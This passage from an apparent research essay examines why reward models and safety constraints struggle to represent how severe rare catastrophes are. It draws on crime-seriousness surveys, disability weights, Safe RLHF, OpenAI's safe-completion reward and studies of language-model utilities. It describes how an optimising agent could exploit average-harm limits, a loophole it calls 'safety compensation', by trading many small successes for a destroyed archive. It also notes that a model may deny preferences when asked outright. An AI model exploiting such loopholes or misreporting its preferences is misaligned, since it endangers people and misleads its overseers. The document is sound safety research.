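The formula also implies that a theft would have to be worth roughly half a million dollars to score as high as a killing. Taken at face value, the ratings make a killing 36 times as bad as stealing $1, but the theft that matches it is about 500,000 times as large. That amount is an extrapolation, since the largest theft used to fit the formula was $10,000. People may also have trouble telling such large sums apart, since they rated arson that caused $500,000 of damage slightly lower than arson that caused $100,000 (22.3 against 24.9).

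The ratios also depended on how people recorded their ratings. In a preliminary experiment, 40 students rated 30 crimes twice, once with numbers and once by drawing longer lines for worse crimes. A crime whose line was 10 times as long as another's had a number about 40 times as large. The two scales agreed closely only after the researchers adjusted the line lengths to correct for people's tendency to avoid extreme answers.

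Scores fitted to comparisons are probably compressed further. Wolfgang and colleagues quote the psychologist S. S. Stevens's observation that a scale built from inconsistency in people's judgments grows roughly as the logarithm of one built by magnitude estimation. If this holds for Bradley–Terry scores, each extra point of difference would multiply seriousness by the same factor. Suppose one outcome is known to be 10 times as bad as another, and the reward model scores it 2 points lower. A 12-point difference would then mean that one outcome was a million times as bad as the other.

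This would be an easy way to recover large magnitudes, but the estimates would depend heavily on the ratio for the known pair. If that ratio were 8 instead of 10, the estimate for the 12-point gap would fall from 1,000,000 to about 260,000. The method would also fail for obvious but trivial faults, such as typos.

### Adding the scores up

The Bureau of Justice Statistics hoped to eventually publish a crime rate that gave more weight to serious crimes, which would mean adding scores together. On the survey's scores, eleven pickpocketings of $10 add up to slightly more than a killing. If a reward model compressed severity in the same way, an agent could make up for one disaster with a modest number of small successes.

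Critics also doubted that people see two offences as twice as bad as one. Wolfgang and colleagues describe two studies in which Ken Pease and others asked people about this directly.

| Judgment of two offences of the same type | 1974 study (286 people) | 1978 study (222 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than twice as serious as one | 48.2% | 75.2% |
| Exactly twice as serious | 31.8% | 18.0% |
| More than twice as serious | 19.9% | 6.8% |

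The later study concluded that the seriousness of offences is not additive. Wolfgang and colleagues replied that the percentages don't show how far the seriousness of a combined offence differs from the sum of its parts, and tested this with two-part offences. They estimated that people would score a kidnapping combined with a $10,000 theft at 25.6, lower than the 32.9 from adding the separate scores. For a minor injury combined with the same theft, the estimate was 15.1, higher than the sum of 13.2.

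The two methods mostly gave similar results for smaller thefts. Thefts above $10,000 made up only 0.1 percent of simple thefts in a set of Philadelphia records, so Wolfgang and colleagues considered simple addition good enough in practice. This is reasonable for an index of everyday crime, but less reassuring for a developer concerned with catastrophes, because the sums were least accurate for the largest losses.

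### Twenty deaths and one

Several crimes in the survey differed only in the number of victims.

| Crime | One victim | Twenty victims | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb in a public building; victims die | 43.9 | 72.1 | 1.6 |
| Factory pollutes a city's water; victims die | 19.9 | 39.1 | 2.0 |
| Factory pollutes a city's water; victims fall ill but need no treatment | 6.9 | 19.7 | 2.9 |
| Bomb in a public building; victims suffer injuries that need no treatment | 33.0 | 30.5 | 0.9 |

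Psychologists call this weak response to numbers "scope insensitivity". An agent that treated the scores for fatal pollution as losses and minimised the expected loss would accept a 50 percent chance of killing 20 people, an average of ten deaths, to avoid killing one person for certain.

The Bureau of Justice Statistics suggests that the bombing with 20 injuries may have scored lower because nobody rated all 204 crimes, so people who rated that bombing may not have seen the one with a single injury. This may explain the reversal, but it doesn't seem to explain the weak response in general. In another preliminary experiment, people who rated ten very serious crimes, including both fatal bombings, scored the one with 20 deaths only 12 to 15 percent higher than the one with a single death.

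Some of the weak response to the number of deaths may be reasonable, because people were rating crimes, and a crime's seriousness includes the offender's guilt. A bomb that injured nobody scored 24.5. The first death added 19.4 points, while each of the next 19 added about 1.5. Guilt also affected the scores when the harm was the same. A husband fatally stabbing his wife scored 39.2, compared with 27.9 for a wife fatally stabbing her husband. Annotators who compare an agent's actions might also judge how careless the agent was and pay less attention to how much it destroyed.

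Other research finds that people respond weakly to large numbers of victims even when there is no offender to blame. *Compassion Fade*, a 2014 paper on charity, cites earlier experiments in which people saw saving a life as less valuable when it was part of a larger tragedy. People who believe that every life counts equally can still respond this way. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* attributes this to feelings, which images and stories arouse easily but large numbers don't. *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, a 2026 paper by Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler, reports that brain responses also diminished as the number of lives at risk or lost in foreign countries rose.

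If annotators share this habit, collecting more ratings will reproduce it more precisely. Losing 200,000 medical records would seem only 27 times as bad as losing one if ratings grew with the number of records as ratings of theft grew with the amount stolen.

### Fixing the scale for comparisons of illnesses

Public health researchers ask how bad a condition is for one person and then calculate the total for a population, rather than asking how bad it is for millions of people to be ill. The Global Burden of Disease study, an international project begun in the 1990s, gives each condition a disability weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (death).

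To set the study's 1996 weights, a panel of health experts judged how many people with one condition were equivalent to a given number with another. Critics objected to both the method and the panel, so the 2010 study used simpler questions and collected answers from 30,230 people in 167 countries. *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* (Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues, 2015) describes the procedure and an attempt to repeat it in Europe.

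Respondents first read short descriptions of two people and say which one is healthier. The descriptions omit the names of the conditions, which might carry a stigma. Probit regression, which assumes Gaussian errors, converts the choices into scores. Like Bradley–Terry scores, these have an arbitrary zero and unit, so they cannot show how close a condition is to death.

Respondents then answer population health equivalence questions, which compare two health programmes. One prevented 1,000 people from getting an illness that causes rapid death. The other prevented N people from getting an illness that isn't fatal but causes lifelong problems, where N is 1,500, 2,000, 3,000, 5,000 or 10,000, chosen at random. Respondents say which programme did more good. If the two did equally well, then

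N × disability weight = 1,000 × 1

so a tie at 1,500 people implies a weight of 0.67, and a tie at 10,000 implies a weight of 0.1. Researchers use the answers for a few conditions to place all the comparison scores on the scale from 0 to 1. The questions don't reach the mildest conditions directly. Mild anaemia, with a weight of 0.004, would tie with the fatal illness only if N were 250,000.

*The global epidemiology and health burden of the autism spectrum* reports results from the 2021 edition of the study and describes the same two steps, so the method is still in use.

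A developer could write similar questions for the hospital's archive, asking whether it is better to prevent one archive from being destroyed or N archives from being muddled. An annotator who finds the two equally good at N = 1,000 considers destruction 1,000 times as bad as muddle. No ordinary preference dataset contains a pair like this. Because the question states no probabilities, it avoids the errors people make with small chances in gambles, but annotators must still take the size of N seriously.

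### The equivalence questions in Europe

In late 2013, 30,660 people in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden took an online survey that covered 255 conditions. The researchers selected respondents from existing internet panels to match each country's population aged 18 to 65 by age, sex and education.

Each country's scores correlated closely with the combined scores for all four, with coefficients from 0.94 to 0.98. People who compared the same pair twice gave the same answer about three quarters of the time.

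The equivalence questions worked badly because answers changed too little with the number of cases prevented. If a condition has a weight of 0.3, preventing 1,500 cases does as much good as preventing 450 deaths, and preventing 10,000 cases does as much good as preventing 3,000 deaths. A consistent respondent would therefore choose a programme that prevented 1,000 deaths over one that prevented 1,500 cases, but not over one that prevented 10,000. In the survey, raising the number of cases from 1,500 to 10,000 increased the share who chose the programme for the non-fatal illness by only 12 percentage points among the least educated respondents, 16 in the middle group and 19 among the most educated.

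The answers also varied little with the severity of the condition. Haagsma and colleagues think many people may have answered at random, which would pull every share towards 50 percent. The 2010 study's respondents were more sensitive to the numbers and the severity. About 93 percent of them had higher education, compared with 25 percent in Europe, and they had sought out the survey. Part of the scope insensitivity in such surveys may therefore reflect inattention rather than a considered view that numbers matter little.

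Haagsma and colleagues abandoned these answers and borrowed the scale from the 2010 study. For the 172 conditions that appeared in both studies, they fitted a smooth curve from their own comparison scores to the logit of the 2010 weights, log(weight/(1 − weight)). They then used the curve to calculate weights for all 255 conditions. The weights ranged from 0.004 for mild anaemia and slightly impaired distance vision to 0.677 for severe multiple sclerosis.

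When a weight is small, adding a fixed amount to its logit multiplies the weight by a nearly constant factor. The European weights span a factor of about 170, but their logits span only 6.3 points. A reward model trained on comparisons can thus represent large ratios of harm with a narrow range of scores, if the developer has enough anchors to convert scores into amounts of harm.

Haagsma and colleagues acknowledge that the fallback added no new information about how illness compares with death. Developers could likewise use existing disability weights to set a scale for injuries and diseases, but no earlier study has set one for destroyed archives.

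*Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands* (Haagsma and Charalampous, 2024) again used a fitted curve to place comparison scores on the scale. *Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea* (Ock, Ahn and colleagues, 2016) included "full health" and "being dead" among the options people compared. Including them removes the need for equivalence questions, but it again makes the size of the gap depend on the assumed pattern of errors.

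*Disability weights from a household survey in a low socio-economic setting* reports a survey of 677 people in Cape Town. The values people gave to the anchor conditions ran in the opposite direction to the comparison scores. The researchers left these values out because using them would have given the worst conditions the lowest weights.

*How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?* reports a Japanese survey of 37,318 people that kept the equivalence questions. Its weights correlated highly with the global ones, but 24.3 percent differed by more than a factor of two.

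Haagsma and colleagues suggest that health professionals could set the scale afterwards, though the weights would no longer reflect only the public's views. Developers might accept that compromise more readily. Many annotators could rank the outcomes, and a few carefully interviewed people could answer the equivalence questions.

Developers would also need more data on each outcome than they usually collect. If the three versions of the European questionnaire went to equal numbers of people, each condition appeared in about 2,800 comparisons, but an answer in a preference dataset typically appears in one. The public health researchers had a fixed list of conditions to score, whereas a reward model has to score answers nobody has seen before.

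The wording of the question matters even with this much data. Profound intellectual disability got a weight of 0.213, lower than the 0.365 for chronic back pain without leg pain. Haagsma and colleagues note that respondents may not think of people with some disabilities as "ill", so asking who is healthier may understate the severity of those disabilities. Asking annotators which answer is more helpful could understate severity in a similar way.

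### Multiplying by people and time

Disability weights never exceed 1, yet the burden of a disease can be enormous, because researchers multiply each weight by the number of people affected and by how long they are ill:

burden = (deaths × years of life lost per death) + (people ill × disability weight × years ill)

Public health researchers measure the burden of disease in disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs. For an illness, they multiply the number of people affected by a disability weight and by the duration in years, so nobody has to judge directly how bad it is for 10 million people to be slightly ill. Mild anaemia has a weight of 0.004, so if 10 million people have it for a year, the burden is 10,000,000 × 0.004 × 1, or 40,000 DALYs. A death 40 years early adds 40 DALYs, so the anaemia counts as much as 1,000 such deaths.

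The same approach could give the hospital's archive its full value. Suppose the archive holds the records of 200,000 patients, and annotators judge that losing one patient's records is 5 times as bad as missing the benefit of a quick move. Multiplying the two numbers makes losing the whole archive 1,000,000 times as bad as missing that benefit. Annotators can judge a fivefold difference, and the hospital's database supplies the number of patients. If annotators rated the whole loss directly, and their ratings grew as slowly as those for theft, they would rate it only about 135 times as bad. An agent would then choose the quick move at a risk of up to 1 in 136 of losing the archive.

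An error in the judgment about one patient changes the total by the same proportion. If the true figure is 10 instead of 5, the total loss is 2,000,000 instead of 1,000,000. A developer might want a more detailed estimate that multiplies the number of patients by the share who would be harmed, the severity of the harm and its duration. Such an estimate has more inputs that could be wrong, and errors in the same direction would multiply, as they do along a chain of gambles.

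Multiplication also assumes that each additional person affected adds the same amount of harm, and the objection to adding crime scores applies here too. A hospital that lost one patient's records could ask the patient to repeat some tests, but a hospital that lost 200,000 patients' records might have to close, which would also harm patients whose records were stored safely elsewhere. A developer would have to estimate that extra harm separately. For other catastrophes, such as the extinction of a species, it isn't clear what to count.

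At the other extreme, if severity is multiplied by the number of harms, enough trivial harms can outweigh any disaster. If a curt email is worth −0.01, sending 100 million of them is as bad as destroying the archive. Some people would accept that, just as some would accept that mild anaemia in 10 million people is as bad as 1,000 deaths. Others would say that no number of curt emails could be as bad as losing the archive, and a developer who multiplies is rejecting their view.

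## Can a separate harm score or penalty supply the missing magnitude?

Developers can keep good answers from making up for disasters by scoring harm separately and limiting it. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach for language models. It trains a reward model on helpfulness alone and a separate cost model on harm. The policy then learns to be as helpful as it can within the limit on harm, as scored by the cost model.

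### A zero for harm

Annotators first mark each answer as harmful or harmless, and call it harmless only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories. They then compare two answers to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harm. Judging the two separately raised agreement between annotators from 62 percent to 69 percent on helpfulness and 67 percent on harm.

For each comparison, the cost model's loss has three terms:

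loss = log( 1 + exp( −(c(worse) − c(milder)) ) )
 + log( 1 + exp( −s(worse) × c(worse) ) )
 + log( 1 + exp( −s(milder) × c(milder) ) )

Here c is the cost of an answer, "worse" means more harmful, and s is +1 for an answer marked harmful and −1 for one marked harmless. The first term is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The other two treat each label as a comparison with an imaginary answer that is on the border between harmless and harmful and has a cost of 0. Ordinary Bradley–Terry scores have no common zero, so these labels add a reference point that is the same for every prompt.

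A separate harm score or penalty doesn't add a unit for measuring how bad an outcome is. A "harmful" label sets no upper limit on the harm score, whether the answer is an insult or a plan for a pandemic, and a unanimous comparison has the same problem. Comparisons could separate the insult from the plan only if both were answers to the same prompt. Annotators would then all agree, so the gap between the two scores would have no upper limit either.

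### What an average lets through

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to cost 0 or less. They found this hard to guarantee for every possible answer, so they limited the average cost instead. Training maximises

average reward − multiplier × (average cost − limit)

and adjusts the multiplier as it goes, raising it while the average cost is over the limit and lowering it afterwards. After three rounds of this with a 7-billion-parameter model, the share of answers that annotators marked as harmful had fallen from 53.08 to 2.45 percent. Seven fixed multipliers between 0.01 and 100 gave worse results than the adjustable one. These percentages count harmful answers and don't weigh them, so a model whose remaining failures were all severe could have the same 2.45 percent.

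An average harm score also depends on the scale of the individual scores. Suppose a clean move of the hospital's records scores −1, a destroyed archive scores 10, and the limit on the average is 0. A policy can then destroy one archive in every 11 jobs. If a destroyed archive scored 1,000,000, the limit would allow about one in a million. This is the same break-even calculation as before, with the safety margin of the clean moves in place of the benefit of speed.

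Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this problem "safety compensation". In their example, one answer has a harm score of −10 and another has a score of 5. The average, −2.5, satisfies a limit of 0 even though the second answer is harmful. They also tested a model whose average score was under the limit before training, although nearly half of its answers were harmful. Training it with the limit on the average made it no safer.

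Giving every harmless answer a harm score of exactly 0 would stop harmless answers from compensating for harmful ones, but avoiding mild harms could still leave room for severe ones. Suppose muddling an archive scores 1, destroying one scores 10, and the average score must not exceed 0.01. The policy may muddle ten archives in every 1,000 jobs or destroy one, so if it learns to stop muddling archives, it can destroy one and stay within the limit.

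Changing the multiplier can't correct this, because it multiplies every harm score by the same number. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) interprets the multiplier as a "shadow price for harmfulness", meaning how many points of reward offset one point of harm. The researchers find the multiplier by a simple search on a small set of prompts, then use it to choose among a model's answers without retraining the model. In the hospital example, a multiplier of 100,000 would make a destroyed archive count for 1,000,000, but it would also raise a muddled one to 100,000.

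The multiplier on the harm score depends on where the developer sets the limit for average harm and on how much helpfulness the model must give up to meet it, not on the severity of any particular harm. If a model in training stops swearing at users, its average harm score falls, the multiplier falls with it, and the penalty for destroying an archive shrinks too.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, try to make the average limit more reliable by setting aside some prompts for a final test. They accept the trained model only if the test shows, at a chosen level of confidence, that its average cost is within the limit. Otherwise, their procedure returns no model.

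Such a test can easily miss a rare disaster. If a model destroys one archive in 10,000 jobs, a test of 1,000 jobs has a 90 percent chance of including no destroyed archive, in which case neither the average harm score nor its spread would reveal the danger. The main version of the test relies on the sample average being roughly normally distributed, which is a poor assumption for harms this rare. An alternative version uses Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't need that assumption but requires a known range of scores. If that range is 1,000,000 points, estimating the average to within one point at 95 percent confidence would take about 1.5 trillion test answers.

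This team also trained the cost model on comparisons alone, without the harmful and harmless labels. The model's costs therefore have no fixed zero, so a limit of 0 doesn't correspond to any particular level of harm.

### Harmless answers with high costs

In Safe RLHF, annotators must say which of two answers is more harmful even when both are harmless. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) argues that this can push a harmless answer's cost above zero, the range meant for harmful answers, merely because the other answer was milder. Five answers to a prompt produce ten comparisons but only five labels marking an answer as harmful or harmless, and the imbalance grows with the number of answers. The paper gives a five-answer example in which the comparisons outweigh the labels and a harmless answer is scored as harmful.

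This count seems to misrepresent Safe RLHF. The loss that Dai and colleagues published has two label terms for every comparison, so ten comparisons come with twenty label terms. Suppose five answers are labelled harmless, and the cost of the most harmful one has risen to 0. Each comparison with a milder answer pushes that cost up with a slope of at most one half, while the accompanying label term pushes it down with a slope of exactly one half. The cost would therefore not rise any further if the model could score each answer independently.

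Real networks can't score each answer independently, and they do make such mistakes. The cost models from the three rounds of Safe RLHF put between 84.5 and 95.6 percent of test answers on the correct side of zero. Pandit and colleagues found that the older kind of cost model gave too much weight to keywords. In one case, a novelist asked how a character could pick a lock and was told that this isn't realistic without a lockpick. The older model scored this harmless answer 0.80 and classed it as unsafe, while their own model scored it 0.05.

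Their cost model is a classifier trained only on harmful and harmless labels, and it outputs a number between 0 and 1. Its output matched human judgments of safety about 92 percent of the time. Dai and colleagues had also tried using a classifier's output as the cost, but it reduced harm much less than their combined model did. The two teams used different data and training methods, so it isn't clear which kind of cost model is better at detecting harm.

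The harm classifier is a worse measure of severity than the pairwise comparisons, which at least recorded which of two harms was worse. The classifier's score reflects the estimated probability that an answer is harmful, so an obvious insult may score higher than instructions for a catastrophe that look like ordinary chemistry.

Pandit and colleagues also replace the adjustable multiplier with a fixed one, and apply it only when the average cost is over the limit:

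average reward − weight × max( average cost − limit, 0 )

They prove that the best policy under this formula exceeds the limit by at most ε if

weight ≥ R_max / ε

where R_max is a bound on the reward. The idea is that a policy can gain only so much reward by breaking the limit, so a heavy enough penalty makes any large violation a net loss. If R_max is 10, keeping within 0.001 of the limit takes a weight of 10,000. In practice they use a moderate weight, which they find is enough.

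The guarantee covers the average cost, not the cost of each answer, as they acknowledge. When the classifier gives every clear harm a cost of about 1, a limit of 0.001 allows roughly one harmful answer in 1,000, and that answer could be the command that deletes the archive.

### Limiting something other than the average

A developer can also apply the limit to individual answers, to the frequency of failures, or to the whole distribution of harm scores. Each option requires the developer to know something different about severity.

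| What the limit covers | What the developer must know about severity |
|---|---|
| Average cost | How bad each harm is relative to the others |
| Every answer | Which answers count as harmful |
| Share of answers past a threshold | Where the threshold lies and what share is tolerable |
| Average cost of the worst cases | How bad each harm is relative to the others, and how many cases to include |
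| Chance of exceeding each level of harm | Which harms are worse than which |

Peng and colleagues try to limit the cost of every answer. They replace each negative cost with 0, so that harmless answers can't compensate for harmful ones, and penalise the average of the resulting costs. If the penalty's multiplier could grow without limit, this would rule out all harmful answers, however severe. With any finite multiplier, ten muddles still add as much to the penalty as one destroyed archive. If the cost depends on what happens, an agent also couldn't comply with a complete ban, since even a slow, careful move has some chance of destroying the records.

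In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) try to train a model on new material without weakening its safe behaviour. They do this by limiting the share of failures. For each of 5,000 examples of a safe answer, they measure how much less likely the model has become to give it. In their main experiments, at most 5 percent of these answers may exceed a threshold of 0.1 on their scale, which means becoming about 10 percent less likely. They prove that a limit on the average would be much looser, because nearly half of the examples could exceed the threshold even if the average had to stay below 0.05.

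This method needs no severity scale, but it counts every failure past the threshold equally, whether the prompt concerns an insult or a nerve agent. A developer could instead set a separate limit for the worst outcome, allowing, say, one destroyed archive per million jobs, but choosing that limit well still requires knowing how bad the loss is.

Suppose the risk that a quick move destroys the archive varies evenly from 0 to 1 across jobs. If the limit is one destroyed archive per million jobs, the most rewarding policy chooses the quick move whenever the risk is below about 1 in 700. An agent that valued the archive at only 700 times the benefit of speed would make the same choices. To match the true loss of 1,000,000 times that benefit, the developer would have to lower the limit to one destroyed archive per 2 trillion jobs.

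A robot's average penalty can stay within a safety limit even when its worst runs far exceed it. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a robot that receives no penalty in 90 runs out of 100 and a penalty of 100 in each of the others. Its average penalty is 10, well within a limit of 25, but its worst tenth of runs averages 100. They tested five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks, and the worst tenth of runs averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. One algorithm had an average penalty of 19, within the limit, while its worst tenth of runs averaged 139.

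As the penalties got stricter on the crowded navigation tasks, the robots' performance dropped to a low level before their worst runs came within the limit. On two simulated running tasks, several methods controlled the worst runs and kept performance high. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that this works when a policy can reliably produce runs that are both safe and successful. If so, even with a perfect severity scale, a developer might have to choose between a dangerous system and a useless one.

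In these tasks, the cost is a count of rule violations, so nobody has to estimate its scale. In the hospital's case, the average cost of the worst tenth of jobs would still depend on the number assigned to destroying an archive. If one job in 1,000 destroys an archive and the others have a cost of zero, that average is 0.1 when destruction is assigned 10, and 10,000 when it is assigned 1,000,000. The worst cases also rarely come up in training. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* addresses this by training a second sampler to look for low-scoring outputs.

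The last row of the table describes first-order stochastic dominance. A new policy meets this standard if, for every level of harm, it is no more likely than a reference policy to exceed that level. The standard depends only on the order of the harms, so changing the harm score for destruction from 10 to 1,000,000 makes no difference, and muddling fewer archives cannot make up for destroying one more. But the standard is only as strict as the reference policy. If the reference destroys one archive in 1,000, the new policy may do so too.

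*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) builds a training method on this idea. Often neither of two policies dominates the other, so the method uses a weaker standard. It ranks each policy's answers from the lowest harm score to the highest, compares the two policies' scores at each rank, and averages the amounts by which the new policy's score is lower, counting 0 wherever it is higher. This average must be at least 10.

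The relaxed version restores the scale of the costs because it measures gaps in points, but it can miss a catastrophe. If the new policy's cost is 11 points lower at 99.9 percent of the ranks, the average is 10.99 and the policy passes, however bad the remaining one answer in 1,000 becomes. The method guarantees lower risk only if there are no ranks where the new policy's cost is higher, and the researchers report that such reversals typically shrink towards zero during training.

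They can also give more weight to the most harmful ranks. A version that counted only the worst cases gave safe answers 97 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for Safe RLHF and 55 percent for the starting model. The judge was the same cost model used in training. On HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests, an outside AI judge rated this version less harmful than Safe RLHF on 28.6 percent of prompts and more harmful on 24.9 percent. That difference is smaller than the variation between training runs.

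### Helpfulness multiplied by safety

OpenAI combines the two scores differently. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes the reward it used for safety training in GPT-5, released in August 2025:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores lie between 0 and 1. For safety, an answer that fully complies with OpenAI's content policy gets 1, a severe or definite violation gets 0, and a borderline, minor violation gets a score in between. An answer can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and suggesting safe alternatives.

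Multiplying helpfulness by a safety score has an advantage over subtracting a cost, because an answer with a safety score of 0 gets a reward of 0 however helpful it is. But 0 is the lowest possible reward, so a severe violation scores no lower than a perfectly safe but useless answer, which also gets 0.

Suppose a model can give a safe answer with a helpfulness of 0.5, or a fuller one with a helpfulness of 0.9 that may turn out to be a severe violation. If p is the chance of that, the fuller answer has the higher expected reward when

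0.9 × (1 − p) > 0.5

which holds for any risk below 44 percent. If a severe violation scored −1,000 instead of 0, the limit would be about 1 in 2,500. The limit also depends on how good the safe answer is.

| Helpfulness of the safe answer | Risk below which the 0.9 answer wins |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 44% |
| 0.1 | 89% |
| 0 | 100% |

Rewarding indirect help therefore makes refusals more pleasant and also leaves the model with less to gain from giving a risky answer. If a bare refusal scores 0.1 and a refusal with good alternatives scores 0.5, having the second option halves the risk the model would accept.

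A defender of this reward could reply that the grader reads the whole answer and can lower its safety score for the risk of harm, without waiting to see whether harm occurs. In the example, the safe answer wins whenever the fuller answer's safety score is below 0.56, so it doesn't matter that the scale stops at 0. Annotators have the same advantage when they judge actions instead of outcomes. OpenAI's policy on illicit behaviour partly supports this reply, since its criterion is whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harm, which is a matter of risk.

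The grader's safety score then has to account for how severe the harm would be, because the formula can't distinguish severe harms from minor ones. To reject an answer with a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a pandemic, the grader must give it a low score even though it will almost certainly do no damage, while giving a high score to an answer with the same chance of causing a minor theft.

Some gambling also remains if the grader is inconsistent. Suppose it gives a borderline answer a safety score of 1 in 60 percent of cases and 0 otherwise. With a helpfulness of 0.9, that answer's reward averages 0.54, which is higher than the safe answer's. An agent rewarded after the outcome would face the original gamble, because the grader would score either a clean move or a destroyed archive.

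### Milder failures

OpenAI measured how harmful the remaining failures were as well as how common. A language model graded the harmfulness of the unsafe answers to 620 prompts related to biological risks. It rated 14.7 percent of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 percent for o3, an older model that OpenAI had trained to refuse. The two models also differ in many other ways, including general ability.

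In a controlled experiment with two smaller models that differed only in their safety training, the one trained with the new method also failed less severely. Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, rated a third fewer of its answers as clearly unsafe. Before reinforcement learning began, the new method also taught the model to choose between a full answer, a limited one and a refusal with alternatives. The experiment changed this earlier stage and the reinforcement learning together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of grading violations by severity.

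OpenAI's harmfulness scale combines severity with likelihood. For example, an answer counts as "low" if the worst harm would be moderate but is unlikely. A vaguer answer about a dangerous virus could score lower because it is harder to act on, even though the worst possible result is still a pandemic. The vaguer answer would be safer, but its lower score would not mean that the possible harm is less severe.

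The levels overlap for rare catastrophes. An answer with a one in a million chance of causing a pandemic fits the descriptions of both "negligible", because the harm is extremely unlikely, and "high", because the worst case is severe. The grader is instructed to consider likelihood and severity in separate steps but to output only the combined level, so OpenAI's figures don't show how much of the improvement came from each.

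## Can a language model's own judgments supply severity?

OpenAI's graders are language models, trained on far more text about pandemics, accidents and data losses than any annotator could read. A developer could ask such a model how bad a destroyed archive is and train a reward model on the answer. For this to work, the model has to rate destruction as far worse than a muddle, and its numbers have to stay consistent when the question changes. If the same model is used as an agent, its actions have to be consistent with those numbers too.

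### Fitting a scale to a model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of events. These included receiving a kayak, a US government shutdown, and catastrophes such as an asteroid impact that causes global devastation. Each question described two events and asked the model to answer "A" or "B" to show which implied state of the world it would prefer. The researchers usually asked each question ten times. They also swapped the order of the options, because a model with no preference often picks the same letter every time.

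They then fitted a version of Thurstone's model in which each outcome has its own average utility μ and its own spread σ:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √( σ(A)² + σ(B)² ) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, the researchers started with a random selection of pairs. After each fit, they added pairs of outcomes with similar estimated utilities and few previous comparisons. This resembles the ladder of intermediate outcomes, but it can't measure how far the asteroid lies below the other events if a model always prefers every one of them to the asteroid.

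The models' rankings were coherent. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. But the fitted utilities ranged only from about −3 to 3. An agent that maximised utility on that scale would accept a 1 in 61 risk of falling from the best outcome to the worst in return for a gain of 0.1.

### Lotteries and exchange rates

A scale based on inconsistent answers may not predict choices between gambles, so Mazeika and colleagues also asked models about lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They compared each lottery's fitted utility with the expected utility of its outcomes. The average difference between the two was smaller in more capable models. For events with unstated probabilities, such as an election, the correlation between this difference and a model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge,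 was −0.68.

This is some evidence that the scale carries cardinal information about ordinary outcomes, but much weaker evidence that it does so for rare disasters. On a scale six points long, a 1 in 1,000 chance of the worst outcome instead of the best lowers expected utility by only 0.006. If a model left out that risk, its average error would hardly change.

The researchers also worked out exchange rates, such as how many lives in one country a model treats as equal to one life in another. They fitted a curve to the utility of saving N people from each group:

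U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

This curve often fitted very well, which is a problem for using it to measure severity. On this curve, saving ten times as many people always adds the same amount of utility, whether the number rises from 1 to 10 or from 100,000 to a million. An agent that maximised this utility would be indifferent between saving 1,000 people for certain and an even chance of saving either one person or a million. Human ratings of crimes also grew slowly with the number of victims.

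The curve also turns small differences in utility into large exchange rates. Suppose saving ten times as many people adds 0.3 points. Moving one country's curve by 0.3 points, a twentieth of the whole scale, would then change its exchange rate tenfold. GPT-4o's choices implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life, and a fairly small difference in utility could produce that figure.

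### Changing the question

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether changing how the questions were presented would change the utilities. They translated the questions, added typos, relabelled the options and placed the questions after long software logs. The resulting utilities correlated strongly with the original ones.

However, two lists of utilities can correlate strongly even if one outcome's utility differs greatly between them. For example, if 500 utilities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the worst, a catastrophe, goes from −3 to −6, twice as far from the mean, the correlation between the old and new lists is still 0.99.

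Changing the permitted answers had a more obvious effect. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare saving lives in the same 11 countries, using a rating scale. The model favoured some countries over others, as before, when the scale had no neutral option, but chose "no preference" in every comparison when it had one. The paper concludes that such answers largely depend on how researchers ask. Alternatively, training may have taught GPT-4o to give the neutral answer whatever its other choices imply. Mazeika and colleagues note that a model may deny such preferences when asked outright. In either case, a developer would still have to decide which format to rely on.

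Asking for amounts of money avoids the forced choice, but the amounts are also inconsistent with one another. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, a description of a customer's tastes. Some questions asked for the most the customer would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel room. Others asked how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as attractive as another. If all the answers reflected one set of values, the difference in value between two offers would be the same on average whichever kind of question was used to measure it.

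Depending on the model, the two methods disagreed by more than chance would explain in 42 to 88 percent of comparisons, and clearly favoured opposite offers in 2 to 13 percent. Even the best-fitting set of values missed the average answers by 2 to 6 percent of the typical price for flights and apartments, and by 19 to 45 percent for hotels. Asking the model more times doesn't remove these errors, because they are in the averages.

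The sum of two short steps also differed from the direct answer in 6 to 69 percent of comparisons, and in a small extra test the error was larger with 8 or 16 steps than with two. A developer who used a model to build a chain of gambles would probably run into similar errors. For example, a model might rate losing a day's records at 99 and losing the archive as 500 times as bad. That puts the loss of the archive at 49,500, but the same model might rate it at a million when asked directly.

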